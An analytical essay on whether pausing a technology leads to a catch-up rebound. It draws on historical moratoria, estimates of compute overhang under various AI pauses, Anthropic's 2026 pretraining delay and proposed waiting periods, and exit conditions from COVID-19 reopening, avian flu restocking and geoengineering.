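In May 2025 President Trump ordered another halt to federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research until officials could write a stricter policy. The NIH identified more than 40 projects that might be affected. The order gave officials 120 days to write the policy, and they missed the deadline.

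### A search for overhang in other technologies

These cases involve deliberate pauses in weapons and biology. Jeffrey Heninger looked at a wider range of technologies in AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023) and summarized his answer as "No".

Heninger searched several hundred graphs from two collections of data. The Performance Curve Database has 135 entries, most of which track a technology's cost and production over time. The Discontinuous Progress Investigation has 21 case studies, mostly of record performance. He looked for steady growth, then a pause, then rapid growth back to the earlier trend. When he found this pattern, he checked whether something outside the technology had caused the pause and whether better inputs had caused the recovery.

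The nearest match was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939, when the Second World War diverted industry to other work, and did not properly resume until 1963, when a jet-powered car first broke the record. The record then rose very quickly for two years. The input that had built up during the pause was the jet engine, which engineers had developed for military aircraft during the war but private buyers could not easily get until after 1958.

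Even then, the record didn't quite reach its old trend, and another pause followed. Heninger adds that few people had much reason to build very fast cars. If the record had mattered more, someone might have obtained a jet engine sooner, which would have made the jump more gradual.

The performance of optical cables paused and then returned fully to trend, which makes their graph a better match, but the pause had a technical cause. One generation of cable needed three separate advances at once, so it arrived late and brought a larger improvement. Particle accelerators also alternated between slow and fast progress as old designs reached their limits and new ones replaced them. Neither case is evidence of what happens when a government lifts a ban.

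Heninger also considered Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol from 1920 to 1933. Industrial methods improved during those years and other countries kept making alcohol, so production costs could have fallen suddenly when the ban ended. He found no usable data on costs. Americans drank less after Prohibition than before it, which doesn't suggest a sharp fall in price. But consumption also depends on incomes and habits, and the ban ended during the Great Depression, so consumption is a poor test of whether the technology caught up.

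American nuclear reactors became cheaper in the early 1960s, and then costs rose steeply as safety rules tightened. If the early trend had continued, reactors would now be about a million times cheaper than they are. Supporters of nuclear power hope for a tenfold reduction if the rules are relaxed, which would only return costs to their 1960s level.

This shows that people don't expect overhang everywhere, but the comparison is too easy a test. The trend rests on four years of data, from 1963 to 1966, and no reactor could cost less than its concrete and steel. Heninger himself doubts that the trend would have continued for so long.

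### Why catch-up might be rare

One of Heninger's explanations is that temporary bans tend to persist. The coalition that won the ban usually still exists when the ban comes up for renewal, and the industry that opposed it has less money than before. When a ban ends, some restrictions usually remain. Several of the pauses described above fit this pattern.

| Pause | Planned length | Actual length | What came next |
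|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear tests, 1958 | 1 year | 34 months | A burst of tests, then the partial ban |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Until a conference | About 7 months | Safety guidelines |
| US nuclear tests, 1992 | 9 months | No test by October 2025 | The pause continued |
| H5N1 transmission, 2012 | 60 days | 1 year | Extra review of funding |
| Gain-of-function funding, 2014 | Until a new policy | 3 years and 2 months | A review committee |

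Heninger overstates the 1974 pause by describing it as a ban on all recombinant DNA experiments. Berg's group asked for a voluntary halt to only some of them. Heninger's general point still holds up well, since all four pauses with a fixed length or a promised replacement policy outlasted their first deadline or took years to end.

However, persistence makes a rebound less likely only by making the ban less likely to end. It doesn't make the rebound smaller if the ban does end. Suppose that one ban in five ends completely and that half of those lead to strong catch-up growth. Catch-up growth would then look rare in a historical survey, since it would follow only 10% of all bans, but a government that planned to lift its ban completely after two years would face a 50% chance of it.

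The other explanations do concern the size of the rebound. A new technology depends on investors and skilled people who believe in its future, and a ban makes them doubt it. Money can return soon after the ban ends, but people who have changed careers take longer. A ban may also slow the inputs. Racing cars use a tiny share of the world's jet engines, so jets kept improving without them, but a technology that is a major customer for its own inputs would hold them back by pausing. (Computing power for AI may be such a case.)

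Before the test moratorium began, a 1958 working group of officials, whose conclusions the US State Department's Office of the Historian has published, expected the effect on weapons laboratories to depend on how long a suspension lasted and whether staff believed it was permanent. People who expect to resume their work soon have good reason to keep preparing. A pause that its supporters describe as short and temporary may be easier to agree on, but it may also preserve more of the capability to test.

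### What the search could have missed

Heninger's evidence is weaker than the several hundred graphs make it look. Most of them show technologies that nobody paused, so they can't be used to estimate how often a pause leads to catch-up growth. That estimate requires technologies with a pause that came from outside and then ended. Heninger discusses only a few of these, and only the land speed record, which showed partial catch-up, has good data.

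A handful of cases can't establish that catch-up is rare. Even if half of all such pauses led to full catch-up growth, there would be about a one in eight chance of finding none in a sample of three. It would be better to list pauses first and then check what followed each one. Searching for a catch-up pattern first can miss cases in which growth returned only partly or nobody kept a clear record of performance.

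The test moratorium is the most important omission. It came from a political decision, it ended completely, and it left weapons designers with ideas and devices they hadn't been able to try. The number of Soviet tests then caught up with its 1958 rate in 16 months. That is close to what Heninger was looking for, but it measures testing activity, which can double without doubling the quality of the weapons.

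The effect on warhead performance is harder to judge. Kennedy told Americans that over half of the 1961 Soviet tests emphasised new weapons and that the tests had brought "some substantial gains", especially in making powerful warheads light enough for missiles, but had not given the Soviet Union superiority. The Bethe panel's estimates of weight and efficiency remain secret, so outsiders can't tell whether Soviet warheads returned to their earlier rate of improvement or exceeded it. The moratorium is therefore a clear counterexample for testing activity and a possible one for warhead capability.

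The naval treaties are a weaker counterexample. After readers suggested them, Heninger examined each navy's total tonnage. The figures seemed to show an overhang for the United States and perhaps Italy, but not for the other great powers. He then concluded that the data were too unreliable to use, with some figures apparently wrong by a factor of ten. He also argued that tonnage mostly reflects how much a country chooses to spend on its navy. The growth in aircraft production supports this argument.

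Heninger's explanations for why catch-up is rare also apply less well to the test moratorium than to a commercial product. Soviet weapons designers didn't need investors and had no reason to change careers, and their government kept paying them because it expected to need them. The government could also leave the moratorium at any time. Because military cases are missing from the survey, it is a better guide to what happens when a ban discourages a market than to what happens when rival governments pause but keep preparing.

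## Whether AI would leap ahead after a pause

Like the makers of ordinary products, AI companies depend on investors, but they also have rivals at home and abroad, which gives them a strong reason to keep preparing during a pause. We therefore can't tell from Heninger's survey whether AI would leap ahead afterwards. That depends mainly on what developers could keep accumulating during the pause.

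### What keeps growing under each kind of pause

Developers need chips, algorithms, data, money and staff to make AI more capable. Chips supply computing power, or *compute*, which developers use to train new models, test ideas and run finished models for customers. Better algorithms give the same performance with less compute.

A cap on training runs stops the least, because it forbids only the largest runs. Companies can still buy chips, improve algorithms in smaller experiments, collect data and earn money from existing models. AI may even keep becoming more capable under the cap. Caputo (2025) points out in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that planned AI laws mostly assume that progress comes from larger pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge amount of data. But companies increasingly get improvements by letting a finished model reason for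 longer before it answers. These gains make a cap less effective, but they also shrink the overhang, because developers have less unused capability to release when the cap ends.

A halt to all capability research would also stop algorithms from improving, at least where governments could enforce it. Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic writing in a personal capacity in 2026, thinks algorithmic research would be much harder to monitor than compute because it depends less on expensive, conspicuous equipment. Chip makers would still improve their products, since people also buy chips for video games, science and running existing AI models.

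If the halt covered chip production too, developers would have only their existing chips. This could also slow progress in algorithms, because researchers need compute to test new ideas. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) builds this dependence into a model of AI's time horizon, the length of task an AI system can complete, measured by how long the task takes a person. In the model, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon. The paper acknowledges that the assumed dependence is contestable, because it rules out runaway progress in algorithms without more chips.

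A pause's effect on money, staff and data depends on how broad it is. AI Impacts describes feedback loops in which more capable systems earn revenue, attract investors and researchers, speed up research and gather data from their users. Any pause weakens these loops. But under a pause that only caps training runs, companies could keep selling their existing models, so most of the money and staff would probably stay.

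### How large the overhang could be

AI Impacts suggests measuring an overhang in orders of magnitude (factors of ten) of training compute. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that OpenAI's compute grows about 2.2-fold a year, or 0.34 orders of magnitude. Carlsmith cites a 2024 estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months. At that rate, developers can do 2.8 times as much work with the same compute after a year, a gain of 0.45 orders of magnitude.

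Together, these trends raise *effective compute* (compute adjusted for better algorithms) 6.2-fold a year, or by 0.79 orders of magnitude. The table shows what would build up during a two-year pause.

| Type of pause | Growth in chips | Progress in algorithms | Overhang (orders of magnitude) | Possible jump in effective compute | Retained delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on training runs | As usual | As usual | 1.6 | 39-fold | 0% |
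| Same cap, but investment falls | Half speed | Half speed | 0.8 | 6-fold | 50% |
| Halt to capability research | As usual | None | 0.7 | 5-fold | 57% |
| Halt to research and chip production | None | None | 0 | None | 100% |

The last column assumes that developers can use the whole overhang at once. After a halt to research, for example, they could jump by 0.68 orders of magnitude, which would normally take 0.86 years. They would still be 1.14 years behind the baseline, or 57% of the two years.

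These figures are very uncertain. The 95% range for the halving time is 5 to 14 months, so the 39-fold jump could be anywhere from 16-fold to 135-fold. Epoch AI also expects compute to grow more slowly as projects get larger, because each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year between starting a project and using it. At the current pace, a trillion-dollar cluster of chips would arrive around 2030, but these lead times would delay it to around 2035. Because lead times are long, many chips ordered before a short pause would still arrive.

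On the other hand, AI is now speeding up AI research. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports an estimate by the nonprofit evaluator METR that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as it did historically, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. If effective compute grew twice as fast, a one-year cap would build up as much overhang as the two-year cap in the table.

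Developers might not be able to use such a large overhang straight away. AI Impacts argues that a training run with 10^28 calculations would go better if the developer had done one with 10^27 a year earlier. Some improvements to algorithms also work only at large scale, so researchers could not fully develop them under a cap. Some of the delay from a cap would therefore probably remain after it is lifted, though nobody has a good estimate of how much.

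### The case that a pause backfires

The main argument against a pause is that it would hinder alignment, the work of making AI systems reliably do what their developers intend. Opponents of a pause say that researchers make progress on alignment by testing ideas on real models and correcting what goes wrong. During a pause, researchers could study only existing models. Afterwards, models could improve too quickly for anyone to study each new level of capability.

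At the usual rate, effective compute takes about 15 months to grow tenfold. If a developer caught up fully within six months of the end of a two-year cap, it would have to fit two and a half years of growth into those six months. Researchers would have only about three months for each tenfold increase.

Opponents also point to the years before 2020, when there were no general-purpose language models worth studying. Alignment researchers mostly worked on theory, and much of it has turned out to have little bearing on the systems that companies later built. This is a fair warning about theory without experiments, but it applies less to a pause today, which would leave researchers with models far more capable than anything they had in 2020 and plenty still to learn about them.

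Laggards could also catch up while the leaders were paused. Using the eight-month estimate, Carlsmith calculates that a developer with 10% of a paused leader's compute could match the leader in a little over two years, and one with 1% could do so in about four and a half years. AI Impacts notes that a cap on training uses up the leaders' advantage and increases the number of close competitors. A company with five rivals at the same level will find it much harder to delay a risky model than a company with a long lead.

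The leaders' rivals may include countries that never joined the pause. Opponents of a pause expect those countries to recruit researchers who dislike the restrictions, and these researchers may be among the least cautious. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, estimates that Chinese developers are four to eight months behind American ones and would take about a year to catch up if American development stopped. Catching up would take longer than the present gap because Chinese companies train their models partly on the outputs of American ones and use algorithms discovered in the United States.

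### Why the time gained may matter more

Even with full catch-up, a pause certainly helps if dangerous AI would otherwise have arrived before the pause ended. Lifland and colleagues expect that companies will be able to fully automate AI research in 2027 unless they deliberately slow down. If they are right, a two-year pause starting now would delay full automation by at least a year.

The case is less clear if dangerous AI is further off. Suppose the most useful period for safety research begins when effective compute reaches 10 times today's level, and AI becomes dangerous at 1,000 times today's level. The next table compares two-year caps on training, assuming developers use up any overhang within six months after a cap ends.

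| When the cap starts | Share of delay retained | Useful period begins | AI becomes dangerous | Length of useful period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | n/a | Year 1.3 | Year 3.8 | 2.5 years |
| Now | 0% | Year 2.3 | Year 3.8 | 1.5 years |
| Now | 50% | Year 2.4 | Year 4.8 | 2.4 years |
| When the useful period begins | 0% | Year 1.3 | Year 3.8 | 2.5 years |
| When the useful period begins | 50% | Year 1.3 | Year 4.8 | 3.5 years |

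Opponents fear an early cap followed by full catch-up, which removes a year of the most useful time without postponing the danger. felipecalerof makes a similar point in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, that pausing and resuming too early may leave researchers with no more time in the critical period, or with less. But if half of the delay remains, the useful period is only about two months shorter and the danger arrives a year later. A cap that starts later never shortens the useful period in this example, although researchers would spend two years of it with models at the lowest level.

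So the argument that a pause would backfire holds only if developers use up nearly all of the overhang very quickly. Supporters of a pause doubt they would, because a pause would reduce investment in chips, research and power supply, and fewer people would enter the field. Some add that chip makers failed to keep up with demand in 2023 even without a pause, so they seem unlikely to build up a huge surplus for customers who might never return.

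Their opponents reply that the shortage may have come from physical limits on building factories, or from the market power of one dominant supplier, and that companies would still need chips to run existing models during a pause. Each side seems right about a different kind of pause, because a broad halt that looked permanent would discourage investment much more than a cap that everyone expected to last two years.

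Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, reject the overhang argument more completely in *Isn’t it important to race ahead because of “hardware overhang”?*, arguing that racing ahead would not guarantee gradual progress. An AI system that needed much of the world's compute to run might soon discover algorithms efficient enough to run a thousand smarter systems on the same chips. A modern data centre uses as much electricity as a small city, whereas a person uses about as much as a large light bulb, so AI seems to have a lot of room to become more efficient. If training needs far more compute than running the finished model, developers would also have many spare chips once training ended.

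This shows that a sudden jump could happen without a pause, but it doesn't rule out that a pause would make one more likely. Their stronger argument is that nobody knows how to make AI systems reliably care about what their designers want, and building more of those systems sooner doesn't solve that problem. They also note that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, used the overhang argument in 2023 to justify moving quickly and then set out to build far more computing hardware. That is a good reason to doubt Altman's motives, but it doesn't affect whether the argument is correct.

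Carlsmith takes the risk of an overhang seriously but still thinks even limited or temporary restraint could help a lot. In an idealised case, he calculates that a year of delay is worthwhile if it reduces the risk of an AI catastrophe by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage points. He weighs this reduction against a risk of roughly 0.1% a year from other existential threats and the deaths of 0.75% of people each year, some of which safe, very advanced AI might have prevented. His calculation assumes no harmful side effects, so a slowdown with a large overhang would have to reduce the risk by more.

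He also thinks it is misleading to imagine one long pause after which the race resumes unchanged. He would prefer that developers meet a safety standard before each new stage. Each pause would then be shorter, so less overhang could build up.

### What Anthropic adopted and what Amodei wants in law

On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, announced two measures to slow the company down. Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that the company will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at improving future models.

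Anthropic said that no safety incident had caused the pretraining delay. It wanted more time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers someone would need to steal to copy it. Amodei called the delay an experiment. The company will extend it if it isn't satisfied by January.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls for federal law to go further and proposes five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, independent evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and a way to pace frontier development. The speed limit would begin as a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could lengthen substantially. The government could also block a model's release, training or use inside the company if the risk to the public were unacceptable.

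Amodei doesn't support a pause. He calls stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

Anthropic's own waiting period is much shorter than the one its chief executive recommends for everyone. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026) attributes the gap to pressure from investors and competitors. A law would ease the pressure from American competitors, since they would all have to wait the same length of time.

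### How much delay would survive

The best numerical estimates come from the AI Futures model, a simulation of how AI systems speed up the research that produces their successors. Lifland (2026) used it in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* to estimate the effect of both measures. Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* to estimate when superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, would arrive. The table's middle columns give Lifland's estimates, and the last column gives Gould and Bostock's.

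| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60-day wait | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days |

Lifland's figures in the second row are for a wait of 60 to 90 days. He found that the six-week pretraining delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days if research continued, or about 5% to 7% of the six weeks, though he thinks the model's estimate is slightly low.

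The waiting periods cause delays longer than the periods themselves because they apply again to each new model, so it is fairer to compare the delay with the whole time the rule is in force. The AI Futures median forecast for automating nearly all white-collar work is July 2027. If a 60-to-90-day rule began in January 2027 and moved that date back by 3.5 to 5 months, it would have been in force for about 10 or 11 months by then. The retained delay would be roughly 40% of that time, still a far larger share than for the pretraining delay.

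Suppose each new model takes 12 months of research at the original pace and doubles the speed of research. Suppose also that companies must wait two months before using a new model for research, and keep using the previous one until then.

| Research speed with the newest model | Months to the next model without a wait | Months with a two-month wait |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times the original pace | 6 | 7 |
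| 4 times | 3 | 4 |
| 8 times | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Total | 10.5 | 13.5 |

In the first row, researchers complete two months' worth of work during the wait. The remaining ten months' worth takes five months at double speed, so the total is seven months instead of six. In general, each wait causes a delay of

wait × (1 − old research speed / new research speed)

Here the delay is one month for every model. The lost month isn't made up later, because nobody has stored up the work the new model would have done. The delay also reduces the benefit of the feedback loop in which better models help build still better ones.

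Most of that loop continues if pretraining is delayed by six weeks. Researchers keep using the best existing models, improving algorithms and preparing data, so the delayed training run starts with better algorithms and data than it would have had in November. The company loses only the extra help the new model would have given during those six weeks. Under the formula above, a loss of two to three days out of 42 means that the new model would speed up research by only 5% to 8% over the models already in use. If it were much more useful than that, the company would lose more time.

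By the same formula, even a 60-day wait has a limited effect. Gould and Bostock point out that research continues during the wait with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the newest one. In a September essay, Amodei hoped pacing would provide "even an extra year or two", but Gould and Bostock conclude that his current proposals would not.

### How far to trust the estimates

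The figures for waiting periods are medians from wide distributions. Lifland generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Anthropic's rule covers only models that advance the frontier, so a company with a similar rule could keep using minor upgrades without waiting. Congress is also unlikely to pass a law by January 2027.

The baseline is even less certain. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) includes a variant of the model in which AI systems are slower to learn which research results will be useful in the real world, a skill that is hard to measure and therefore hard to train. Changing this one assumption moves the forecast date for automating nearly all white-collar work from June 2027 to February 2029, a shift of 20 months. That is several times the delay from a 60-day wait.

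But a waiting period has less effect when AI speeds up research more slowly, so it would help least in the scenarios that already leave more time. The AI Futures Project considers this an advantage, because people who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself would expect the rule to have few drawbacks and could accept it.

Gould and Bostock's results come from the same model, so they don't provide independent support. Nobody has tested any of these predictions against a real slowdown. Still, the gap between the two kinds of measure is easier to believe than the exact number of days, because it follows from what each measure stops.

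### What could follow when the limits end

Critics worry that companies could spend a pause preparing to make up for it. The AI Futures Project considered a temporary halt that would require companies to use all their compute to run existing models for customers. It warned that companies might generate training data for later use, and that human researchers would keep finding ways to run models more efficiently. Both would contribute to the first training run after the halt.

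A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) had a similar suspicion about Anthropic's delay. The commenter asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would now spend the compute on post-training, the later stage in which developers refine a model. If so, the pause might be little more than a normal gap between training runs. Another commenter thought an employee would probably expose such a deception.

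Other parts of Anthropic's plan could slow the company for longer. Constantin reports that dozens of people who used to make its models more capable now work on safety and security, and that more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, are following. Capability research continues during a delay in pretraining, but moving these researchers reduces it, and the reduction would last past January unless the company moved them back.

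Competition would put Anthropic under pressure to make up any progress it lost during a pause. Amodei describes six weeks as a very substantial delay when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. His strategy also depends on staying near the front, because he thinks a leading company has more influence over the safety practices of others. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that this strategy encourages other companies to race towards superintelligence too.

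Ending a waiting period would probably cause a smaller jump than ending a long cap on training. Companies would have at most a few months' worth of models they had not yet used for research. Research would speed up once they could use those models, which counts as a rebound, but companies would not recover the months already lost. Progress should therefore roughly follow the shift curve.

Lifland supports waiting periods but wants longer ones. The AI Futures Project's earlier proposal would have barred companies from using a model for AI research until perhaps nine months after it finished training. Another of its options would require them to use at least 70% of their compute for outside customers and 25% for safety research with published results, leaving 5% for making models more capable. This would slow progress much more than a short wait, but companies would have a lot of compute that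 they could switch back to research if the rule ended.

International agreements could last much longer than national rules and so leave even more compute unused for capability work. The AI Futures Project compares this unused compute to "dry tinder" that could cause a very fast takeoff if the agreement collapsed. Its treaty plan therefore includes a way for countries to destroy each other's compute if that happens.

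A different weakness of a purely American limit is that China could determine when it ends. The AI Futures Project expects the United States to speed up again if Chinese dominance became imminent, and thinks national limits could gain at most a year or so. Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years, so he wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate with China. If the talks failed, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing. But by then they would have used up some or all of their lead, so they would have less room to slow down again if a new model looked dangerous.

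## Exit conditions that limit a rebound

An *exit condition* is a requirement that a government or company must meet before it relaxes or ends a slowing measure. When China lifted most of its COVID-19 restrictions in December 2022, only about 40% of people over 80 had received a booster. Making a booster target for that age group an exit condition could have prevented many deaths. Six conditions can make a rebound smaller or less likely, though any of them can fail.

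### Shrink the stored hazard before lifting

Few Australians had caught COVID-19 by mid-2021, so reopening was bound to increase infections, much as it was later in China. The Australian government wanted to know how many people to vaccinate before reopening.

The Doherty Institute's *Doherty Modelling Report* (2021) simulated outbreaks of the Delta variant that began with 30 infections, once 50% to 80% of people aged 16 and over had received two vaccine doses. With light restrictions, contact tracing and no vaccination, each case would infect 3.6 others. The table shows the results if adults of all ages were vaccinated in no particular order. The last column gives the long-run share of time that strict measures would be needed if high case numbers weakened contact tracing.

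| Two-dose coverage (16 and over) | People infected by each case | Deaths in 180 days with light restrictions | Time under strict measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | 6,845 | 75% |
| 60% | 1.7 | 4,060 | 46% |
| 70% | 1.5 | 1,520 | 22% |
| 80% | 1.3 | 980 | 0% |

Even with 80% of adults vaccinated, each case infects more than one other person, partly because that is only about 64% of the whole population. The aim was therefore to keep the later epidemic small enough for hospitals to handle, without expecting herd immunity. Australia's leaders set the threshold at 70% for the first stage of reopening and 80% for the next. Conway, Walker and colleagues (2023) explain in *COVID-19 vaccine coverage targets to inform reopening plans* that 60% was the minimum on health grounds. The risk and economic cost of further lockdowns raised the target to 70%.

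The assumption of 30 initial infections soon became unrealistic. In September the Doherty Institute (2021) said it was retesting the thresholds because some states were reporting far more than 30 cases a day. Conway and colleagues found that starting with thousands of infections made the epidemic larger if reopening began at 70%, but had little effect at 80%. Moderately strict measures between the two thresholds removed most of the difference.

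New South Wales and Victoria roughly followed that advice. According to Australia's official COVID-19 Response Inquiry, the country reached 70% on 20 October and 80% on 6 November. The Delta waves were declining by then. The Burnet Institute's *Commonwealth COVID-19 Response Inquiry* (2023) cites modelling in which Victoria's restrictions that year prevented more than 5,000 deaths compared with voluntary caution alone. Much of the benefit lasted because people got vaccinated while the restrictions delayed the wave.

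Omicron reached Australia in late November. The Doherty Institute had warned that the targets would need revising if a variant escaped the vaccines. In its test of a variant that made vaccines half as effective, each case infected an average of 2.0 others at 80% coverage, the same number as for Delta at 50% coverage. The Australian Bureau of Statistics' *COVID-19 Mortality in Australia* reports 4,300 deaths from November 2021 to April 2022, more than four times the 980 in the table.

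This condition can fail because the stored hazard grows back after the government measures it. Vaccination still seems to have limited deaths. The 4,300 deaths amount to about 0.17 per 1,000 people, compared with 1.2 per 1,000 in Hong Kong, where Omicron reached many old people who had not had two doses.

### Lift on a measured state, not on a date

An exit date chosen in advance can't reflect a new variant or a slow vaccination campaign. Conway and colleagues quote British advice from February 2021 to relax measures "based on data and the situation at the time".

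After an outbreak of avian influenza, farmers want to restock the farms that officials have emptied, but new birds are susceptible and the virus may still be circulating. Fatoyinbo, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Spatial Metapopulation Modelling of HPAI Control and Poultry Restocking on Jolly Island*, simulated restocking on a fictional island with 560 recorded outbreaks. For each possible restocking date, they ran the model 200 times, refilling 20% of the empty capacity. A run counted as a rebound if the number of infectious farms later rose more than five above its level on the restocking date. They had set the highest acceptable chance of a rebound at 0.20.

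| Restocking date | Estimated chance of rebound |
|---|---|
| 1 February | 0.935 |
| 15 February | 0.660 |
| 1 March | 0.815 |
| 15 March | 0.775 |
| 3 May | 0.340 |
| 17 May | 0.225 |
| 24 May | 0.180 |
| 28 June | 0.000 |

The risk of a rebound fell from 0.935 to 0.660 in two weeks but then rose again, so projecting the early decline forward could have wrongly suggested that restocking would be safe by March. Restocking fewer farms didn't make an early date safe either. Refilling just 10% of the empty capacity on 15 March still gave a 0.64 chance of a rebound.

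The first acceptable date, 24 May, is uncertain because it depends on 36 rebounds in 200 runs, compared with 45 for the week before, and chance could easily explain that difference. The 95% range for the rebound probability on 24 May is about 0.13 to 0.23. A stricter rule could require the top of the range to be below 0.20, which would delay restocking by only a week, to 31 May.

The model's assumptions are a bigger source of error. Fatoyinbo and colleagues chose its transmission rates without fitting them to the outbreak, and the data end on 7 April, so every acceptable date is a forecast. A separate analysis of what appears to be the same policy on 15 March gives a risk of 0.533 instead of 0.775, with no explanation for the difference. Infections also rose slightly in March without any restocking, so some of the simulated rebounds would probably have happened anyway. A government should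 use such a model to decide when to start testing farms, and should test them before allowing any restocking.

Governments may also adjust how they measure an exit condition to suit their plans. *Public Health Management of the COVID-19 Pandemic in Australia* notes that the country's reopening plan counted people as soon as they were vaccinated, whereas the modelling counted them about two weeks later, when they were protected. Coverage rose from 70% to 80% in 17 days, or about eight percentage points in two weeks. A state that officially reached 70% may therefore have had the protection that the model expected at about 62%, and projected deaths were more than twice as high at 60% as at 70%.

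The plan also required both the country and the individual state to reach each target, but the federal government later ignored this condition in its public statements. The Grattan Institute's *The Doherty modelling suggests the Government's COVID reopening plan is reckless* objected that governments, not the modellers, had written the plan, and that it weakened contact tracing and lockdowns while both were still important. The decline of the Delta waves suggests these weaknesses did little harm at first, but the states with large outbreaks had kept more restrictions than the deaths column of the table assumes.

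Even an exit condition tied to a measured level can turn back into a date. *Modelling herd immunity requirements in Queensland* describes how Queensland announced when its border would reopen, based on a forecast of when vaccination coverage would reach 80%. Omicron arrived in Australia before the border opened.

It would help to fix the definition of the target in advance and have someone other than the government measure whether it has been met. Nuclear rivals would need to go further because each has a strong reason to cheat. Each side would need to verify the other's compliance, and both would need to take about the same time to reverse their measures.

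### Release gradually

Lifting the measure gradually limits how much of the stored hazard can return at once, gives people time to adapt, and lets a government stop if something goes wrong. Staggering vaccination campaigns between places works similarly.

Parker and Irvine suggest phasing out solar geoengineering slowly enough to limit the extra warming to 0.2°C per decade, about the fastest rate expected under ambitious emissions cuts. At that rate, each degree of cooling would take 50 years to phase out. Jones and colleagues simulated 50 years of geoengineering that left the world 1.2°C cooler, which would take 60 years to phase out, longer than the programme itself. Allowing 0.5°C per decade would shorten this to 24 years, but Parker and Irvine note that most researchers consider that rate of warming dangerously fast.

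This warming would add to any warming from new emissions. If greenhouse gases were still adding 0.2°C per decade, the total would be 0.4°C per decade, twice the limit. The operators couldn't begin a safe phase-out until greenhouse warming had nearly stopped. If removing carbon dioxide from the air lowered the temperature by 0.1°C per decade, they could withdraw 0.3°C of cooling per decade and finish in 40 years.

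A limit on the computing power used to train AI could also rise gradually. AI Impacts prefers safety tests for training runs, or perhaps a rising limit, to a temporary fixed limit. A fixed limit could end suddenly if it expired, a court struck it down or a foreign breakthrough alarmed the government.

But a limit that rises too slowly also creates an overhang. Suppose the compute available to developers grows fourfold a year, or 0.6 orders of magnitude, while the limit rises by 0.2 orders of magnitude a year. The gap then widens by 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, so after five years it is 10^(0.4 × 5), or about 100-fold. The table also shows the gap if available compute grows 2.2-fold a year, Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI.

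| Yearly rise in the limit | Gap after five years, compute growing fourfold | Gap after five years, compute growing 2.2-fold |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,024-fold | 52-fold |
| 0.2 orders of magnitude (1.6-fold) | 102-fold | 5-fold |
| 0.4 orders of magnitude (2.5-fold) | 10-fold | None |

The rising limit is still much safer than a fixed one if either ends suddenly. However, closing a 100-fold gap without a jump would require letting training runs grow faster than the available compute for years. If compute kept growing fourfold a year and the limit rose tenfold a year, the limit would take five years to catch up. If compute growth slowed to a doubling every two years and the limit kept rising by 0.2 orders of magnitude (about 1.6-fold) a year, it would take about 40 years.

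A regulator could avoid this by limiting the gap. For example, it could always hold training runs to a tenth of the compute developers could otherwise use. With compute growing fourfold a year, each level of training compute would arrive about 20 months late, and a sudden repeal could cause at most a tenfold jump. However, the delay would never grow beyond those 20 months.

All these schedules depend on someone keeping to them. A 60-year phase-out would have to last through about 15 four-year terms of government, and the government in any of them might want to speed it up or abandon it.

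### Limit the inputs as well as the use

If a measure stops an activity but lets people keep accumulating the means to do it, the potential hazard grows while the measure is in force. The 1958 nuclear test moratorium left the weapons laboratories open, and Soviet testing soon made up for the pause after the moratorium ended. The interwar naval treaties deprived shipyards and armour makers of work, which slowed rebuilding once the treaties ended.

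Suppose an AI company would normally double its stock of chips every year. After a three-year cap on training, it has eight times as many chips and can use them all the day the cap ends. If a quota on chips had instead limited it to doubling its stock over those three years, it would already be using all its chips when the quota ended. To go faster, it would have to buy more, and chip makers would need time to expand production.

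AI Impacts argues that making compute more expensive creates no overhang. That claim seems slightly too strong, because companies could save the money they would have spent and chip designers could keep improving their products. But companies would need time to turn that money into working data centres, so the rebound should at least be slower.

Limiting the supply of an input can also make limits on its use easier to enforce. AI Impacts notes that as the world's total compute grows, inspectors will find it harder to monitor all training runs above a given size. A quota on chips would slow that growth. Waiting periods for new AI models also limit an input, because they withhold models that would speed up further research.

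In geoengineering, the input is carbon dioxide. McCusker's simulations with low emissions had fairly small rebounds even after 80 years, which is a strong argument for cutting emissions while the particles are in use.

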